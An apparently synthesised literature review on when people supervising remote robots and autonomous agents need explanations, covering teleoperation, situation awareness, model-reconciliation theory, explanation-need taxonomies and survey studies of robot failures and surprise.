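# When and Why People Need Explanations from the Autonomous Agents They Operate or Supervise

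## Supervising an agent from a distance

Robots now work in collapsed buildings, nuclear plants and other places where people cannot safely go, and somebody outside has to direct them. Often that person still does most of the driving. *Telesystems*, a set of robotics lecture slides (Murphy, 2019), describes remote control by a human operator as the state of the practice in most American military and public-safety robots. Newer machines do more by themselves, such as picking a route, refusing a dangerous command or searching a whole floor. A robot, vehicle or program that chooses some of its own actions is an agent, and the person who directs or supervises it is its operator.

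An agent that makes its own choices can puzzle its operator. If a robot turns back from an open corridor, or stops at a staircase it climbed an hour ago, the operator has to decide whether to leave it alone, correct it or take the controls. Knowing the robot's reason might help, but it might also take time the operator does not have, or make a bad decision look sensible. The question of when operators want explanations is therefore separate from the question of when explanations help them supervise better.

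### From steering to supervising

In teleoperation, an operator controls a robot from a distance, command by command. For example, an operator in a van outside a building might use a tracked robot with two cameras, a laser scanner and an arm to inspect the building after an earthquake. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025) describes an interface for rescue and inspection robots in which direct control means driving with a gamepad. The robot helps with little beyond calculating how the arm's joints must bend to bring the gripper to a chosen point. The operator steers around rubble, judges whether a gap is wide enough and sets the flippers that lift the tracks over a step. The robot makes almost no decisions, so there is little to explain, though a slow or broken link can still leave the operator unsure what is happening.

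The first choice a remotely operated robot makes for itself is to refuse a command. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remote driving over rough ground, use the term safeguarded teleoperation for systems that check each command and suppress any that would lead to a hazard. The operator may push the stick forward and find that the robot stays where it is. In shared control, the operator's commands and the agent's corrections together determine the motion. For example, the operator aims for a doorway and the robot adjusts the path to avoid a fallen beam. In Murphy's slides, the person usually makes the deliberate decisions and the machine supplies the reflexes. The operator still steers, but must also watch for differences between the commanded and actual motion. Feng and colleagues warn that a robot that overrides reasonable commands can erode trust.

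At higher levels of autonomy, the operator approves the robot's actions instead of steering it. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, tested a firefighting robot that proposes three nearby destinations, waits for the operator to pick one and then drives there. Four volunteers used both this robot and a joystick-driven one, for up to 15 minutes each. With the joystick they crashed more often (a median of 3 times against 0.5) but explored far more of the rooms (87.5% against 37.5%). Four people are too few to settle much, and hardware and software faults disrupted the tests, but the result suggests that handing over the steering can have drawbacks. In contrast, *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports that performance with a two-armed construction robot rose as the robot took on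 more of the work, and was best in the fully automatic mode. Those tests took place in a calibrated laboratory under conditions defined in advance, which a damaged building does not offer.

In supervised autonomy, the agent carries out the task while a person sets goals, monitors and can intervene. For example, an operator might tell a robot to map the second floor, then watch it work. Fabian and von Stryk's interface displays the planned path and a list of tasks, and the operator can pause or stop the mission at any time but has to halt it before changing it. The robot may also make requests, such as for confirmation that a shape in the camera image is a victim. How much attention the operator must give depends on the robot. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) sets out levels ranging from machines that need continuous supervision to machines that consult an expert only when they detect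 a need for one. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* cites the extreme case of the Mars rovers, whose operators write a program each day for a full day of autonomous work.

When something fails, the operator has to move from monitoring to diagnosis. Suppose the robot halts on the stairs and the bar that tracks its task turns red. The operator has to work out whether the stairs are really impassable, the scanner is dirty or the map is wrong, and then decide whether to send the robot on, choose another way up or drive it by hand. Driving it by hand is a takeover, in which control passes from the agent to the operator. Takeovers tend to come at bad moments because the operator inherits a situation that the automation could not handle. According to Murphy's slides, the more autonomous the process, the harder it is for a person to react to a problem quickly and correctly.

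Real systems mix these modes, which Feng and colleagues treat as points on a continuum. A single mission can pass through several of them, so an operator who is only watching may be steering five minutes later.

### What distance removes

A firefighter standing on that staircase would hear masonry shift, feel a step give way and see the whole landing at once, while the operator in the van has two camera pictures. *A Flexible Framework for Virtual Omnidirectional Vision to Improve Operator Situation Awareness* (2023) compares the view through a standard camera to tunnel vision, and Murphy's slides compare it to looking through a keyhole. In the experiments reported in *SPOT* (2026), which presents a system for controlling humanoid robots, operators with a conventional first-person view lost track of objects that left the narrow camera frame and spent extra time searching for them. A wider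 view cut that search time substantially.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, list further losses for people who assist driverless cars from a control room. Video weakens depth cues. Sound, if there is any, arrives degraded and competes with control-room noise, and the operator feels no motion. Feedback also arrives late, so Fabian and von Stryk print the frame rate and delay in the corner of each camera picture to show the operator how old the view is. However, Mutzenich and colleagues point out that a vehicle's sensors can pick up things that a person on the spot would miss.

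Remote operators also miss what happened before they looked. A driver at the wheel builds up knowledge over the whole journey, but a remote operator who serves several vehicles "drops in" to a scene without it. The operator in the van may not know that the robot has already tried the stairs twice. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators took about 29 seconds to grasp the situation when the request for help specified a failed plan, and 162 seconds on average when the robot could not specify the cause. This difference doesn't isolate the benefit of stating the cause, because problems that a robot cannot identify are probably harder and would take a person longer to understand anyway.

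### Explanation, status information and transparency

Three sorts of message can fill these gaps, and it is easy to run them together.

Status information covers what the agent is doing, where it is and what state it is in, but not why. The robot on the stairs might report, "Stopped at north stairs. Battery 64%. Mapping task paused." The red bar that marks a failed task is also status information, since the operator still has to find out why the task failed.

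An explanation tells the operator why the agent acted, failed to act or plans to act as it does. The same robot might send the message "Stopped because the scanner shows a gap in the stairs wider than the tracks can cross." Operators often ask why the agent chose one action over another. In an example from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a rover on its way to waypoint B detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead, and the operator asks why it chose C over B. The answer cites the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and the rover could attach a picture of what it detected. The picture matters because an agent can accurately explain a mistaken decision, and the operator needs some way to find out if the "obstacle" is a shadow.

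Transparency means continuously displaying the agent's goals, reasoning or predictions without the operator having to ask. For the inspection robot, this could be a panel kept on screen throughout the mission: "Goal: map second floor. Preferred route: north stairs, low risk. Alternative: east ramp, medium risk. Expected arrival: 4 minutes." Such a panel may well include reasons. Verhagen's firefighting robot, for example, came with a chart of the factors behind its three best and three worst destinations, which the operator could consult or ignore.

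Verhagen uses the words differently, with transparency meaning disclosing information about a system and explanation meaning clarifying that information through causes and relations. "I am going to search in the kitchen" is transparency, and adding "because nobody did yet" makes it an explanation. Much of what an operator would call status therefore counts as transparency. This matters because an experiment that reports a benefit from "transparency" may have tested showing operators a position on a map, a forecast or a reason, and only testing a reason bears on whether operators need to know why.

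### What the operator knows, and how to measure it

Most studies of remote supervision measure some part of the operator's state of mind. The best-known measure is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. For example, the operator sees a heap of bricks on the landing, understands that it blocks the planned route, and predicts that the battery will not last for the detour. In remote inspection, situation awareness also includes judging clearance and relating each camera view to the robot's body, according to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026). Some levels take longer to reach than others. In one driving experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to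 reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds.

To measure situation awareness, experimenters commonly freeze a simulation at random moments and ask questions about it. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a less structured version in which ten people watched eight driving videos and, when each one stopped, described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Experimenters can also use maps. In the rescue exercise of *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), operators annotated a floor plan as a second task while driving, and an experimenter can check such marks against the real building. Self-rating questionnaires are easier to run, but they measure how much operators believe they know.

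A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the agent behaves, which the operator uses to predict what it will do. An operator can have good situation awareness but a poor mental model, for example by knowing exactly where the robot is but being wrong about what it will do at the next staircase. Verhagen argues that without explanations, people credit agents with beliefs and intentions that the agents do not have. The natural way to test a mental model is to ask people to predict the agent's behavior. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 183 people photographs of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI, and asked what the AI would decide about each meal's fat content. Participants predicted the AI's decision correctly 64% of the time.

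Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Verhagen used the simple version, which averages the six ratings, each from 0 to 100. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* measures workload separately from how much of the task the robot controls. The separation makes sense because an operator who no longer steers may find it just as tiring to watch, choose and read.

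Over-reliance means accepting what the agent does or advises when it is wrong. Experimenters measure it by planting errors and counting how often people go along with them. Recording what people would have chosen unaided also helps. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a misleading suggestion easily swayed participants with no prior knowledge of AI from a correct first choice. A trust rating would not reveal over-reliance, since high trust is a fault only when the agent does not deserve it.

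### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Stated demand is people saying that they want an explanation, or asking for one. Measured benefit is people understanding, deciding or performing tasks better with an explanation than without one. Asking people what they want is much easier than testing how well they work, but stated demand may not be a reliable guide to measured benefit.

People's preference for one explanation over another is not a reliable guide to how well they will perform with it. In a second experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the meals themselves with the AI's recommendation shown. Overall, people who also saw explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, against 68% for people who saw only recommendations. Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that listed the ingredients it had recognised to the one that displayed four similar meals. But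 when the recommendation was wrong, participants reached the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% of the time with the similar meals. These were online volunteers judging food, with no robot and no emergency, so we cannot tell from this experiment how large the gap would be for an operator in a van.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants welcomed explanations of an AI's advice on staff rotas, but the explanations changed neither how much advice they accepted nor how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking suggested a possible reason for concern, because participants looked more at the explanation and less at the rota they were supposed to be checking. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites cases in which people preferred and trusted the interface that gave them worse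 results.

Few kinds of evidence about operators address both whether they want an explanation and whether it helps them supervise. Theory can give reasons to expect a need at a certain moment, such as after a surprise, but someone still has to check that operators feel it. Surveys record stated demand across many situations at little cost, but respondents are usually imagining the robot, and their answers don't measure whether explanations affect supervision.

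There is no good substitute for a controlled experiment when measuring whether explanations help, with some people getting the explanation and comparable people not getting it. Both groups should have the same information apart from the robot's reasons. If the explanation also tells the operator where the robot is, and the other group is told nothing, the whole benefit may come from knowing the location. Teleoperation studies often have this problem because many of them compare displays or ways of steering, so they reveal more about the value of status information than about the value of reasons.

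Observing operators at work captures the questions people ask when they have a real machine and a real deadline. But these observations rarely include a comparison group, and an operator who asks nothing may be satisfied or too busy to ask. Studies of people who supervise software agents can test whether findings about robots also apply to an agent with no body or camera, whose operator may have only a record of its actions.

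## Theory: why an operator comes to need an explanation

Most theories of explanation begin with a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. An operator who expects the inspection robot to climb the north stairs has little reason to ask anything if it does, but will want to know why if it turns round at the bottom step. The theories differ on whether the need for an explanation always starts this way, and most do not address whether the answer is worth the time it takes to read.

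### Expectation and contrast

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't name the alternative. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. When surprise prompts the question, the fact is what the person saw and the foil is what they expected.

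The foil, meaning the alternative the operator has in mind, determines which answers are useful. Suppose the operator asks why the robot stopped at the stairs. If they expected it to climb, "the scanner shows a gap wider than the tracks can cross" is a good answer. But if they expected it to take the east ramp, the same answer doesn't help, because a gap in the stairs is as good a reason to take the ramp as to stop. In Miller's example, a woman opens a door because she is hot, but that doesn't explain why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. People are good at inferring the foil from language and tone, but a robot that receives a typed question has less information to infer it from.

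Knowing the foil also lets the robot give a shorter answer. A complete explanation would cite every cause of the stop, but a contrastive one needs only the causes that made the robot stop instead of climb, so it can leave out battery level and arm position. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a 2024 paper on AI advice, warns against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe a small change that would have led to a different outcome. "I would climb if the gap were 10 cm narrower" is counterfactual, and it might be more useful to an operator whose colleague on site could lay a plank.

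Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber accept three kinds of contrast, all of which could come up in supervision. An operator might ask why the robot stopped instead of climbing, why this robot stopped when another went on, or why it stopped now when it climbed the same stairs an hour ago. But Van Bouwel and Weber also recognise plain-fact questions, which people typically ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken chain of causes. For example, a trainee may ask why the robot lowers its arm before driving without having expected anything in particular.

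According to Miller, the primary function of explanation is learning. The psychologist Fritz Heider held that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. For an operator, the answer about the gap also helps predict what the robot will do at the next staircase. Most of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to machines because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect similar explanations from them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) provides some direct support, reporting a positive correlation between surprise and demand for explanations of a kitchen robot.

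### Reconciling two models

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned the mismatch into something a program can compute. The robot has a model of its task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The operator has a different version of that model, which is their mental model of the robot written out exactly. A plan makes sense to the operator if no cheaper plan would reach the goal in the operator's version. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The operator needs an explanation when

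C(π, M_robot) = C\*(M_robot), but C(π, M_operator) > C\*(M_operator).

An explanation is a set of corrections to the operator's model, each true in the robot's model. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The smallest complete explanation has the fewest corrections.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block from one place to another, and its plan has four steps:

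1. Pick up the block.
2. Tuck in the arm.
3. Drive to the second place.
4. Put down the block.

The operator doesn't know that driving has these requirements, and expects the robot to pick up the block, drive and put it down. If each step counts equally, the robot's four-step plan is worse than the expected three-step plan, so tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time.

The operator's model lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot only has to mention the first. The three-step plan then no longer works in the operator's model, and the robot's plan becomes the best one. If the robot mentioned only the second, the operator would conclude that the robot's plan could not work at all, because the operator would not know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

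The smallest explanation can stop working when the operator learns more about the robot. Suppose the operator later reads in a manual that driving requires a lowered torso. They would then expect the robot to tuck its arm and lower its torso as two separate steps, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. To prevent this, the robot can explain from the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. This message is longer, but the plan will then remain optimal in the operator's view whatever else they learn about the robot's model.

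Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method on standard planning puzzles, simulating the human's model by deleting facts at random from the agent's. In a block-stacking puzzle with ten missing facts, the smallest explanation contained only two or three. But on one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed by three facts and nearly two hours when they differed by ten. Faster computers would shorten the search, but the search time would still grow exponentially with the number of differences.

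A more serious difficulty is that the robot has to know what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the operator's model is available in the robot's formal language, and that the operator can find the optimal plan as well as the robot can. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a tired person watching two camera pictures. People also care about more than the number of corrections an explanation makes to their model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some explanations differently even though they are equivalent under the theory.

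An explanation can instead start from the operator's question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "why not the east ramp?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner then finds the best route that uses the ramp, and the operator can see that it would take, say, four minutes longer. Because the operator supplies the foil, the robot doesn't have to guess it. The robot can also choose a plan that the operator would expect, which removes the need for an explanation. This is not always possible, since a Fetch that drove with its arm out to match expectations might fall over.

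Model reconciliation also treats the robot's model as the one the operator's model should match. If the robot detects a gap in the stairs only because its scanner is dirty, a successful explanation would persuade the operator that the gap is real. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow for the operator to dispute the correction and have the robot's model changed instead. For someone supervising a robot, being able to correct its model is at least as important as coming to agree with it.

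### What can lie behind a mismatch

A robot can stand still for many reasons. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) divides the situations that confuse users into disobedience, failure and context-aware behavior, in which the system acts on information the user lacks. The paper illustrates eight cases with invented smart-home scenes. The last column of this table adds invented equivalents for the inspection robot.

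| Group | Case | Household example from Sadeghi and colleagues | Equivalent for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobedience | An earlier rule conflicts with the order | The dishwasher stays off at 7 pm because its owner set a rule to save power at peak times | The robot will not climb because the operator set a tilt limit that morning |
| Disobedience | Another user's goal conflicts with the order | The blinds stay down because someone else is watching a film | The robot holds still because a second operator is using its camera |
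| Disobedience | Circumstances make the order unwise | A household robot leaves the washing indoors because rain is likely | The robot stays put because the landing is sagging |
| Disobedience | The system lacks something it needs | The coffee machine has run out of beans | The battery is too low for the climb |
| Failure | System error | A robot vacuum cleaner spins on the spot because its bumper needs refitting | A dirty scanner shows a gap that is not there |
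| Failure | User error | A printer uses A3 paper because of an old setting on the user's phone | The operator left the robot in the wrong driving mode |
| Context-aware behavior | Suggestion | A message advises closing the windows before a cold, wet night | The robot recommends the east ramp |
| Context-aware behavior | Autonomous action | The lights go off during a party because midnight is the owner's usual bedtime | The robot turns back because its radio signal is fading |

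In each of the first five rows, the operator sees that the inspection robot isn't moving. But the remedies include changing a setting, talking to a colleague, charging the battery and cleaning the scanner, and status information alone does not show which one is right.

Sadeghi and colleagues expect the need for an explanation to rise with the complexity of the behavior and the stakes of the action, and to fall as the user sees the behavior more often. For example, people would want more justification for advice to cool a greenhouse full of seedlings than for a film recommendation. Assuming that familiar behavior needs less explanation is reasonable for a smart home, but may be risky for someone supervising a robot. An operator who has seen the robot stop for twenty real obstacles may not ask about the twenty-first stop, even if a dirty scanner caused it. The taxonomy draws on published research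 and typical uses of smart devices, so it isn't evidence of how often each case occurs.

The operator's own state matters too. An agent's stop may puzzle a trainee but not a veteran. *A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research literature and sorts the causes of a need for explanation by whether they centre on the agent's behavior, the user's mental state or something external. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) comes closer to listing signs that a program could detect. It uses people's own reports from an online study to identify 17 indicators in user behavior, 8 in system events and 14 in emotional states or physical reactions.

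### How strong the need is, and who notices it

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish three levels of need for explanations, which can be unhelpful, beneficial or critical depending on how closely the person and the agent have to cooperate. They argue that a fully teleoperated robot does not need to explain itself because it is an extension of its operator. At the other extreme, an agent with full control may not need to either, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious.

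Explanations are critical when an agent supports a person who has to make the decision, as in medical diagnosis or when a search-and-rescue operator must approve a route through a damaged building. They are beneficial but not critical when the system could perform just as well without them but they bring something else, such as greater trust. Rosenfeld and Richardson add that an explanation may be unnecessary when a bad result would have no serious consequences.

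Their claim about teleoperation holds only if the robot carries out every command and the link works properly. A robot is still teleoperated when its safeguards prevent it from driving forward, but its operator will want to know why it isn't moving. At the other end of the scale, an agent with full control may fail and hand the task to a person who needs an explanation because they have not been following it. The three levels describe how much explanation each way of working normally requires, but a breakdown can change that within seconds.

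Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, object that Rosenfeld and Richardson consider the task but not the user's state at the time. They also point out that people do not always ask for the explanations they need. They classify questions, commands and urgency as direct triggers for an explanation, where urgency means that the agent has noticed something important that the person has overlooked. Indirect triggers include signs of confusion, the agent's uncertainty, conflicting beliefs, and conflicts of interest, in which the two sides understand each other but disagree about the plan.

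Confusion is harder to detect at a distance. Krause and Vossen suggest watching for lowered eyebrows, tightened eyelids and head-scratching, and listening for rising intonation or an "um", which marks greater uncertainty than an "uh". A robot in the same room could use its own camera and microphone for this. The inspection robot's camera points at rubble, so the van would need separate equipment to observe the operator. Even then, a frown at the screen could just as well be a response to a poor picture. Krause and Vossen had not yet built their triggers into an agent.

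### The conditions in one list

These accounts overlap heavily. Together, they suggest that an operator may need an explanation when:

- the agent does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect;
- the agent refuses or changes a command;
- something goes wrong and the operator cannot tell why;
- the agent acts on information that the operator does not have;
- the operator has to approve, reject or choose something and lacks the knowledge to do so;
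- the agent is uncertain, or has detected a danger that the operator has missed;
- the agent is pursuing a rule or goal that conflicts with what the operator wants now;
- the operator doubts the agent's judgment;
- the operator is new to the agent, or wants to learn how it works.

The biggest disagreement is over whether people need an explanation only when an agent's behavior doesn't match their expectations. For Chakraborti and colleagues, a plan needs no explanation if it is already the best one in the person's own model. Sadeghi and colleagues likewise define the need by behavior that departs from expectations. In contrast, Gregor and Benbasat's review of research on explanations in advice-giving software, *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), lists three circumstances in which explanations matter to users. One is a perceived anomaly, but the others are wanting to learn and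 needing a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving a problem.

Supervision gives another reason to doubt that a mismatch is necessary. Suppose the operator and the robot both wrongly believe that the landing is sound. The robot drives on, and the operator, who is not surprised, does not ask for an explanation. If the robot had explained that it judged the landing safe from a single distant scan, the operator might have checked. Surprise is a reasonable guide to when operators will want explanations, but operators are not surprised by errors they share with the agent.

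The papers also differ over who should initiate an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat recommend providing explanations automatically if this isn't too intrusive, and otherwise through links the user can follow. Krause and Vossen want the agent to work out when an explanation is needed. This would meet needs that operators don't voice, but every unneeded explanation would take up some of their attention.

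### Whether an explanation is worth reading

An operator can need an explanation and still be right not to read it. Gregor and Benbasat concluded from earlier studies that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get. SEEV, a model of where people direct their attention, also includes effort as a factor.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, apply the point to people who supervise underwater vehicles and are likely to be under heavy mental load already. Contact with these vehicles is limited and unreliable, so one symptom could have several causes. For example, a vehicle that spirals upwards may be getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. Their system lists the possible reasons and labels its confidence in each as high, medium (40% to 80%) or low.

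Twenty-one people who worked on software for such vehicles, some of them operators, watched videos of three missions. One group saw explanations with several detailed reasons, another saw explanations with one detailed reason, and the third saw explanations with several brief reasons. The third group gave the highest average rating for how much the explanations improved their understanding, 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for several detailed reasons and 5.0 for one. They also gave the highest ratings for whether the explanations were worth reading, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants rated their own understanding and did not have to diagnose a fault, so the experiment supports keeping explanations short but does not show that short explanations save time.

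A calculation with invented numbers shows what the saving depends on. The robot stops, and the operator thinks there is a 60% chance that something is blocking it and a 40% chance that a sensor is faulty. Applying the wrong remedy wastes 300 seconds, and reading an explanation takes 20.

Without an explanation, the operator should treat the stop as a blockage. They will be wrong 40% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 300 = 120 seconds. An explanation that is always correct takes 20 seconds to read, so reading it saves 100 seconds on average. Reading is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator's first guess is wrong exceeds 20/300, or 6.7%.

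If explanations are correct only 80% of the time, whatever the real cause, an operator who follows them will apply the wrong remedy 20% of the time. The expected loss is 60 seconds, plus 20 for reading. The saving falls from 100 seconds to 40, and the break-even doubt rises to 26.7%.

| Doubt about the first guess | Explanation correct | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Result |
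|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Always | 120 s | 20 s | Saves 100 s |
| 40% | 80% of the time | 120 s | 80 s if followed | Saves 40 s |
| 10% | Always | 30 s | 20 s | Saves 10 s |
| 10% | 80% of the time | 30 s | 50 s if read but not followed, 80 s if followed | Costs 20 s or 50 s |

In the last row, the operator is already 90% sure of a blockage. Out of 100 such stops, 90 would be blockages and 10 would be sensor faults. The explanation would wrongly indicate a fault in 18 of the blockages and correctly indicate one in 8 of the faults, so only 8 of the 26 fault explanations (31%) would be right. The operator should therefore treat the stop as a blockage even when the explanation indicates a fault. The explanation takes up time without being able to improve the decision, and an operator who believed a fault explanation would decide worse than one who had no explanation.

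The result depends on how much time a wrong remedy wastes. If it wasted an hour instead of five minutes, a perfectly reliable explanation would be worth 20 seconds of reading at a doubt of just 0.6%. This fits Sadeghi and colleagues' view that the need rises with the cost of the action. Explanations are also more useful if the operator can tell good ones from bad ones, for instance by checking an attached picture.

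The calculation assumes that operators know how confident they should be. An operator who is 95% sure of a blockage would skip the explanation, even though they need it most if that confidence is misplaced.

It also counts only the current stop. If reading the explanation today teaches the operator to recognise a dirty scanner, and that later prevents one 300-second mistake, it will have saved many times the time it took to read. Miller puts this benefit first, and it is largest for new operators, who have the most stops ahead of them.

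Accountability is missing as well. A person who approves a risky route may have to justify that decision afterwards, and may need an explanation to do so even if it would not have changed the decision. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* argues that people cannot exercise timely and accurate control over agents without explanations, and so treats explanations as an intrinsic part of working with them. If an organisation holds the operator responsible for what the robot does, spending 20 seconds on an explanation may be reasonable even in the last row of the table.

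The value of trust is harder to estimate because trust can help or harm supervision. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish trust based on an agent's predictability from trust based on understanding its intentions, which takes more time and information to develop. Either kind could later spare the operator unnecessary checks. But Miller points out that if the aim is to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true one. An operator who trusts the robot because of such an explanation will make fewer checks and miss more of its mistakes.

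## Surveys of when people want explanations, and detection rules built on them

Surveys are a cheap way to test these theories. Researchers show people a robot in a video or a short written scene and ask whether they would want it to explain itself. The results mostly support the theories, since people want explanations more when a robot fails or does something odd than when it works normally. The results are less consistent on whether people most want to hear a reason, and the respondents were not supervising a robot.

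### Ratings of robot videos

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of a robot interacting with a person. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not change the question to fit the answers. The videos covered seven types of situation. The last column of this table adds invented equivalents for the inspection robot.

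| Situation type | Subjects of the videos | Equivalent for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Time, grasp, joke, vision | The robot maps a room as planned |
| Error | Grasping, speech | The robot drops a sensor it was carrying |
| Inability | Grasp height, broken wrist | The robot cannot open a door because an arm motor has failed |
| Uncertainty | Location, path | The robot cannot tell which of two doorways leads to the stairs |
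| Suboptimal behavior | Grasp, path | The robot takes the long way round |
| Unforeseen circumstances | Path, object | The robot finds a fallen wall across its route |
| Norm violation | Conversation, distance | The robot drives too close to an injured person |

In one video, the robot tries to grasp a box but throws it off the table instead. After each video, participants rated six ways for the robot to continue. It could apologise, explain why it had acted that way, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. Participants scored each option from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), according to *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that put the same questions to AI models.

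Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated options in every situation except when the robot was behaving normally and successfully. The other options were rated highly in far fewer situations. An explanation therefore seems a safe default when a robot has detected a problem but cannot tell what response the person expects.

Participants' demand for explanations differed significantly between situations. In STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a news item from a doctoral training centre at King's College London, the lead researcher gave two examples of situations that prompt this demand: a robot breaking a social norm and a robot being unsure how to fulfil a request. In many situations, participants valued an explanation more than an apology or a plain statement of what had happened.

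The result for uncertainty matters most for supervision. A robot that cannot tell which doorway leads to the stairs will probably ask its operator to choose, which is hard to do from two camera pictures alone. If the robot also explains that the floor plan shows stairs on the left but the scanner shows a solid wall there, the operator has evidence to weigh.

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested whether traits such as people's general attitude towards robots predicted what they wanted, and found no significant correlations. If that is right, designers can focus more on the situation than on the user's personality. But a study of 186 people has only about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so it could easily have missed weaker ones.

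Participants had also watched the whole event from outside, so they already knew what had happened. Their low ratings for plain statements of fact may not apply to people who cannot see what happened. For example, an operator who loses sight of the box when it leaves the camera frame may want to hear "the box fell off the table" before hearing why.

### What people want to know after a failure

*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) tested whether a robot still needs to explain a failure when its movements make the cause obvious. In the study, 372 online participants watched a video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but participants did not know that. The six versions of the video differed in how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and in whether it shook its head.

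Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions, but what they wanted explained depended on what they had seen. If the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do. If it did nothing at all, they asked about its earlier behavior. A single stock message such as "task failed, object out of reach" would answer some of these questions better than others.

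People also want explanations for different purposes. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) compared styles of written rationale for an agent's actions. Participants who saw a failure wanted to fix or reprogram the agent, but when the behavior was unexpected without being a failure, they wanted to understand how the agent saw the world. Similarly, an operator whose robot is stuck needs to know what to do about it, while one whose robot has taken an odd but harmless route mostly needs a better mental model of the robot. If the robot is stuck because its scanner is dirty, the explanation should also tell the operator how to clean the scanner or drive without it.

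### How much surprise matters

The video study compared types of situation, while Wang, Calandra and Klös measured surprise itself in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They surveyed 33 students, researchers and academic staff about a kitchen-cleaning robot. Each respondent saw a still picture of the kitchen and read at least three of six short scenes. In the paper's main example, the user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it drives to the dishwasher first, without the cups. Respondents rated their surprise from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) and then said whether they wanted an explanation.

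Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Odds are the chance that someone wants an explanation divided by the chance that they don't, so multiplying the odds by 3.30 doesn't make someone 3.30 times as likely to want one. The predicted chances below use the published estimates and assume that ratings ran from 1 to 5.

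| Surprise rating | Odds of wanting an explanation | Chance of wanting an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 4 | 26 | 96% |
| 5 | 86 | 99% |

Most of the increase comes between no surprise and moderate surprise, by which point nearly everyone wants an explanation. Even among people who were not surprised at all, a predicted 42% want one. If that is right, surprise cannot be the only reason people want explanations, which fits Gregor and Benbasat's view that people also want them in order to learn.

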